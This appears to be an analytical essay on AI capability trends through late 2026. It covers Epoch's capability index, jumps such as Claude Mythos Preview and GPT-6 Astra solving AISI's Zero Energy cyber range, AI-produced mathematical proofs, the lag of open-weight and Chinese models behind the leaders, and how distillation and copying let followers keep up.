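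Whether the 2024 change counts as a discontinuity depends on how long afterward one measures it. In the week o1-mini came out, AI was less than a year ahead of its old trend. A forecast extending that trend to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, would have predicted a score of about 144 points. Fable 5 scored almost 19 points more, equal to nearly three years of progress at the old rate, even though every record after the first two was a small step.

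This result supports the gradualists' claim about precursors. Apart from those first two steps, each leading model had a predecessor that was a few months older and scored a few points lower. Epoch also found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the two straight lines did, so we can't tell from the data whether progress sped up within one month or gradually over a year.

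Opponents of gradualism can reply that a new way of training changed the pace of the whole field, and that extrapolation didn't predict it. This is fair, and it resembles AI Impacts' observation that jumps and changes of growth rate tend to occur together. But the method didn't stay with one company, since Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reasoning models by January 2025. At the new rate, though, a project six months behind trails by 7 points instead of 3.

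### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

Epoch's public index has no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. This version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the model's system card. Its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models followed a line that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

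Some people instead described the jump as eight months of progress in two, based on a comparison of slopes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. That is 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equals 8.6 months at the old one. When Anthropic instead placed the change one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it found a much smaller speedup.

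| Way of measuring | Progress made | Time taken | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the earlier line | – | – | 5.1 |
| Slope since Opus 4.6 | 8.6 months | 2.0 months | 6.6 |
| Slope since Opus 4.5 | 8.2 months | 4.4 months | 3.8 |

The slope since Opus 4.6 depends almost entirely on two models and when Anthropic announced them. If Anthropic had announced the newer model two months later, it would have been only about three months ahead of the trend line. The two models' scores on Anthropic's chart also seem to be only about 8 points apart, which is six months of progress at the earlier rate, not eight. "Five months ahead" is the better summary because it uses all eight earlier models, but it is still a measurement of one model.

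Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a faster trend, one might have expected the next model to be well above the line too.

Mythos Preview's size is the most likely explanation for the jump. It reportedly belongs to a new class of models, larger than the Opus class. Suppose a company has always sold small, medium and large models, each improving by 14 points a year, and then adds an extra-large one that is 6 points better than the large one. Its best score jumps by 6 points once, while each class keeps improving at the same rate. Opus 4.7 would then be on the old trend line because it is the next large model. But Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, and it attributed the gain to human research without giving details. Opus 4.7 may also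 have come too soon to benefit from any help Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's researchers.

Part of the leap may have been Anthropic catching up. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the industry's trend when it came out, so a model far above Anthropic's own trend would have been less far above the industry's. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only half a point above Epoch's trend line. Christiano expects this kind of jump from a project that starts slightly behind.

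### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in cyber attacks

The jump was larger in hacking, the main subject of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

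Other testers had found the two models nearly equal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models' abilities as similar.

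Epoch gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two very different models could both score close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two intervals overlap between three and five months, but Mythos Preview still does better on those tests.

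Mythos Preview's lead was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness. It is less clear that it was much better at finding weaknesses. At 21 organisations that Epoch followed, reports of serious weaknesses were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, which may explain more of the rise than the model's ability does. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if somebody had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

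The 32-step network is a small example of how scoring affects the size of a jump. Completed attacks rose from none to 3 in 10 with Mythos Preview, while its average progress was 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

The trend itself is also uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI has also found that limiting how much computation a model may use in a test changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A model can therefore look further ahead of a trend if its testers give it more time to work than they gave earlier models.

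### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never beat

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) noted that AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer.

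GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so OpenAI's released models went from no success to complete success in eight weeks. The conditions favoured the attacker, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But both generations of model faced the same task.

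Other tests of the same two models give partial credit or cover a range of difficulties. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is by Irregular, a security company that tests AI on real software and hardware as well as on simulated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes two benchmarks of exploit writing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, averages scores on many kinds of task into its own index.

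| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No attempt succeeded | Every completed run |
| FrontierCyber, easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium (Irregular) | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard (Irregular) | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite (Irregular) | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | 78.5% | 100% |
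| General index (Artificial Analysis) | 47 | 53 |

On the graded cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 1.3 to 4.5. That is a large gain for eight weeks, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the result on Zero Energy. The gain was still much smaller than the change from never to always succeeding, but an attack made of many dependent steps would turn a gain of this size into something close to that change. GPT-5.6 Sol could already do more than a tenth of the easy, medium and hard tasks, so anyone following those tests would have known the ability was coming.

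The general index rose by 6 points, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one part of it, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations. The size of the gain also depends heavily on what goes into the index. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that on launch day Artificial Analysis scored both models at 61, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, scores were lower all round, and GPT-6 Astra was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The models were the same, so the firm had presumably changed the tests or how it weighted them.

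AISI's result is good evidence that OpenAI's models gained the ability quickly. It doesn't show whether OpenAI was the only company to have it, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' newest models on Zero Energy.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The most striking run of sudden results came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

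Many of the best-known results came from two companies. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that it published a computer-checked version of the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In early December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the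 five-page paper presenting the result.

A smaller company, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the company's research system ran an Anthropic model that wasn't public. So a group without a leading model of its own could get a leading result, but only because Anthropic let it use one.

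By AI Impacts' method, the 32 solutions in half a year look like a real discontinuity, since they would have taken more than 34 years at the rate of the previous 34. AI Impacts would call a jump of that size moderate. However, the jumps it studied were single events, while these results were spread over six months, which is closer to a sudden increase in the rate of progress.

A steady rise in ability could produce such a run. Mathematicians had already solved most of the famous problems within their reach, so the remaining ones were concentrated just beyond it. An AI that improved at an even pace would solve almost none for years, and then a great many in a short time. Companies also began to use far more computation on these problems, so the number of solutions would probably have risen somewhat even without better models. AI doesn't seem to have found just one easy kind of answer. In the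 top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those people had found over the past decade.

On graded tests of the same abilities, the change looks smaller. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, so that test can barely measure further improvement. But *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, reports a small but real improvement on a set of open problems that Epoch maintains, in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The post also reports that the model set a record on the ECI but gives no figure.

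Several of the proofs cannot be compared this way because the models that found them were not public and have no score on any public index. Epoch's smooth line includes only models that companies chose to release. If a company withheld a much better model, the line would stay smooth, and outsiders might first learn of the model from a proof.

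## How far behind the leader are the next projects?

Three measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The *capability gap* is the difference in points between their best models. The other two are measured in months. The follower's *lag* is how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is now. Its *catch-up time* is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model.

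The gap between two projects can differ a good deal depending on how it is measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Using METR's measure of task length, Mozilla estimated that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they had been at the open-weight models' level 4.4 months earlier. The open-weight models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would need only about three months to reach the closed models' current level. But the closed models would also have improved by then, and if both rates held, the open-weight models would need almost eleven months to draw level.

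Catch-up time can only be forecast until the follower catches up. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Those 130 days were the catch-up time as of September and the lag as of January. Averages of completed cases like this one leave out leads that nobody has closed yet.

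The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days, although neither model had changed. In May 2024, Google released a new Gemini model and went from 7.2 months behind the ECI's trend line to slightly ahead of it. The lag measured on a single day therefore depends heavily on who released a model last, and an average over many days is safer.

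### Why an 8-point gap came out as a four-month lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model averaged 8 points below the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 1 January to 28 May 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. The record has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes about seven months, but Epoch reported a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resampled versions of the index, so a model that was probably somewhat worse could still qualify. When Epoch instead required a higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

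The rest is probably due to the record rising in steps. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on 28 May, with 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had held the record with about 150.5 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to about 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was level with the leader of 17 November, a little over six months earlier. A smooth line between the two records would have passed 151.6 in October, which would make the lag longer.

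Four months is thus closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to the most likely one. An earlier Epoch AI study found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the choice of definition alone can change the estimate by two months.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

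Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the ECI standings for 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 3 points behind, or about two and a half months at the recent rate of progress. Artificial Analysis started a new edition of its Intelligence Index four days later.

| Date in 2026 | Index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
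|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | ECI | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| 27 October | Intelligence Index v5 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | Intelligence Index v5 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | Intelligence Index v5 | First place | About 62 | 61 |

On 27 October Google looked well behind on the Intelligence Index. A day later it was first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though only selected users had access to its new model. Google had caught up with GPT-6 Astra 55 days after that model's release. In November Anthropic regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model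 in seven weeks, came third.

Google's position had changed even faster on the ECI. Its best model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, which was 12 points, or about ten months of progress, behind GPT-6 Astra. Much of that gap probably reflected what Google had chosen to release, since it can hardly have done most of ten months' research in the few weeks before Argon appeared. Flash models are its smaller class, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google had released no larger proprietary model for over seven months.

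These comparisons work only within one edition of an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in an earlier edition of the ECI. By October, when Argon scored 166, Epoch's recalculations had raised GPT-6 Astra to 169, so comparing the two 166s would wrongly suggest that Google had drawn level.

Few models stay in first place for long. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

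Companies keep first place for longer than those figures suggest, because they often replace their own models. For example, o1 overtook o1-mini, also from OpenAI, and together they led for 194 days. OpenAI then led for another seven months in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. OpenAI regained first place 23 days later.

OpenAI's long run as leader in 2025 was also by a narrow margin. From August, the best rival model in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok 4, which scored about 3 points below GPT-5. Grok 4 matched o3, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks before Grok 4 came out. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be reliable. In the data Epoch used for its count, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and by September their order had reversed.

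### Open-weight and Chinese models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, any government, business or criminal group with enough chips can run that model. A well-equipped outsider therefore need not be further behind the leader than the best open-weight model is, even if it does no research of its own.

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is also a rough guide to China's. In Epoch's data from June 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7. The American open-weight models were further behind. Raschka found that the best of them in early December, Amazon's Ergo, had reached a level that closed models passed 177 days earlier. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days.

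| What the testers measured | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber attack skills (UK government tests) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber attack skills (Epoch's index) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
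| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. The Decoder reported that another group, Lyptus Research, put the lag at about 5.7 months using 291 tasks.

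AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late October, more than six months after Mythos Preview, they still hadn't. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identified Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. It scored 160, while GPT-5.5 had 162, Mythos Preview 165 and the newest closed leaders 171. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures can't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

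Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it can never get into the network.

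### Why the choice of tests matters so much

The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured as the time from when a closed model first passes a given score on a test, say 30 percent, to when an open-weight model passes the same score. Recently, this lag was about 8 to 10 months on eight tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on nine public tests. On both kinds of test, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

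The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI also suspects this, and says its own figures may therefore understate the lag. But private tests can exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a model will score lower if the company has set it up badly. Some private tests are also not fully private, since OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions. The figure from private tests is probably closer to the true lag, which could be a month or two shorter.

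The measured gap can change when a benchmark is revised. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index to version 5, in which private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader in the old version and 12 points behind in the new one. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, and the best downloadable open-weight models were 26 points behind. That gap fell by about half when Moonshot released Kimi's weights the following week.

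The revision also separated closed models, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 53 in the old edition at the end of September, but in version 5 they scored 50 and 57. Version 5 had a new test of scientific research and a harder one of programming. It gave more weight to work at which GPT-6 Astra was better, though Gemini 4 Argon itself hadn't become any worse.

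Easy tests can also hide differences between models, so it is hard to track a gap over several years with one set of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call that approach a mistake because each benchmark is a product of its era.

Models with similar average scores can differ widely on individual tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, an average that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult academic questions, Kimi scored 37 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 60 percent. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a computer's command line.

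### What public scores leave out

Release dates are a poor guide to when companies finished their models. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a follower finishes an equal one in June and releases it the same month. The follower would appear to be a month ahead, although it was five months behind. A follower might also hold models back, so release dates can understate or overstate the lag. They measure it accurately only if both companies wait about equally long.

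Some of the largest companies have had better models than the public could use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one, and *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes another, the model behind the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Google let selected users try Argon for two weeks before its public release. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public scores, and Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the levels he compares before their public models did. When leading models are withheld, open-weight models look closer to the front than they are, so the lags in the table are more likely to be too short than too long.

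Public scores also give an incomplete picture of narrow fields, where one company can be ahead even when the overall race is close. In the edition of the ECI that Lee used, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind it in software engineering, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, six models from five companies led its nine tests. A day later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on four of them.

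The choice of field can even change which model ranks first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in the same month. If the ability that matters most is a narrow one, such as finding better ways to train AI, a general index could show several companies level even though one has a large lead in that ability.

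It is even harder to compare how well models do real work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the same information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, while open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as data analysis. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then had the two highest ECI scores. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they didn't meet the standard for an employee either. Eleven tasks are too few for a precise ranking, but the results support the suspicion that open-weight models are further behind at work than on benchmarks.

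Commercial use supports the same conclusion for the earlier models. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, even though it was only 130 days behind on test scores. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open-weight models may therefore have become closer rivals in the market even as their measured lag grew.

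### Close rivals now, and perhaps not later

In late 2026, the rival claim was true of the general abilities of released models. Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level, and Google was at most about three months behind and sometimes ahead. Whether the claim also holds for Chinese and open-weight models depends on how small the gap has to be. A ten-month lag amounts to about 12 points on the ECI, roughly the distance from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Many customers would accept the older model at a lower price. But GPT-6 Astra took over a test network that a model eight weeks older had never beaten, so in some contests even the shortest lag in the table would be too long.

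The same lags would also mean larger gaps if progress sped up. At ten times the recent pace, Google's lag of two and a half months in October would be a gap of 30 points, about the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). The measurements give no reason to assume that the lag would stay the same or shrink in proportion to the speedup. They come from years when the leading companies sold most of their best models within months of building them, and they include no known case of a company that kept its best model to itself for a year and used it to build the next one.

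## What keeps rivals close, and what could leave them behind

Some followers have stayed within months of the leaders while spending a small fraction as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), put together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with so much less to spend can invent better methods than the leader's, reproduce the leader's methods, or train its own models on the output of the leader's models. Only its own inventions could put it in first place. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies invent faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay for more talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If the followers aren't inventing faster, copying probably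 explains much of how they stay close.

### Papers, people, chips and theft

Anyone can read a published method on the day it appears, but using it takes longer. If a training run lasts three months, a follower that understands the method immediately must still wait three months for a model, while the leader keeps working. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish. DeepSeek, for example, publishes many of its methods, so its richer competitors can adopt them.

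Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and can pass it on within days. The evidence for how much this matters is mostly anecdotal. People have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies, such as Mistral AI in France, and from smaller companies to OpenAI. One study of other industries found that a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor measure of technical progress, but Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

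AI companies also buy chips from the same few suppliers, so better chips reach all permitted customers at about the same time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. This helps a follower reach the leader's old level, but a leader that spends ten times as much can still buy ten times as much computation. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, except for those they smuggle in or rent through cloud services.

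Theft could be the fastest way for a rival to catch up. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Something close to this happened in 2023, when Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. But the thief gets only one version of the model, and still has to do the research for the next version or steal that too.

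A follower can also benefit just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories put serious effort into a problem once somebody has solved it. For example, RoseTTAFold, an academic imitation of AlphaFold 2, scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

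When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it hid most of the model's written reasoning, but everyone could see that training a model to reason at length worked. Cloutier and colleagues say every major laboratory was already publishing related research by mid-2024. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

DeepSeek released R1, with open weights and a paper explaining the method, 130 days after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation of the full o1 model, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Raschka considered R1 level with o1-preview. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an improved version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, so the estimated catch-up time doubles depending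 on the tests used.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning and training on it. Even if that is true, DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by trial and error, without worked examples of reasoning. That version was less polished, but it suggests that the central idea mattered more than any text DeepSeek copied.

Cloutier and colleagues think that three times now, a leader has introduced a new kind of model and its competitors have worked out how it was done. Open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved at each stage. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, though. If they had started the last stage with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests than Opus 4.5, the last catch-up would have taken six months.

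### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, it usually goes like this:

1. The follower prepares many tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
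4. It trains the student to predict the stored text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, until the student writes similar solutions itself.
5. It improves the student further by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and a program rewards correct answers.

Strictly speaking, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives "so" a 60 percent chance and "therefore" 30 percent, then writes "so", a student trained only on the text doesn't learn that "therefore" was also likely. Most leading companies do not share these probabilities. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that Google has withdrawn them for every Gemini generation after 2.5, that xAI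 returns none for its current Grok models, and that Anthropic never offered them.

A student model can still learn a lot from a teacher model's text alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved under 1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before training and 3 percent after training on questions and answers. After training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved 52 to 55 percent. The gains were much smaller on a harder set, where it solved 11 percent after training on questions and answers and 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning. A student may also pick up some of the teacher's private training data, which *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out can happen whenever a teacher recites examples it was trained on.

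Companies also distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the technique is widely used to train that year's leading models, with large models teaching smaller ones.

### Why the student usually stays behind

A teacher's answers can show a student only what the teacher can do, and a small student can't absorb all of it. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

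| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes two limits on what student models learn from a teacher through distillation. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters taught models with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion by scoring every token of the answers they wrote. With long reasoning, the students reached 76, 46 and 34 percent of the teacher's accuracy. They were also limited by what they could do before training. A student's average success on one attempt after training never exceeded the share of problems it had previously solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. Distillation mostly made students reliable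 at things they could already do occasionally. All the models were small, and a follower can't use this method if the teacher's token probabilities are hidden.

A student model sometimes becomes better than the teacher it was distilled from. Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, 2026). A follower could also distill from several teachers and then improve the student by reinforcement learning, but at that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, and the follower has to pay for the computation. Distillation makes it cheaper for a follower to get started, but the follower has to do its own work to get beyond the teacher's level.

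Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. The reduction can be much larger if the follower cares only about a few narrow skills.

### How much Chinese companies owe to distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

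Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, so the two companies' data was enough to make a real difference. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, go much further. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, they call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of their details are doubtful. They say DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1's release in January.

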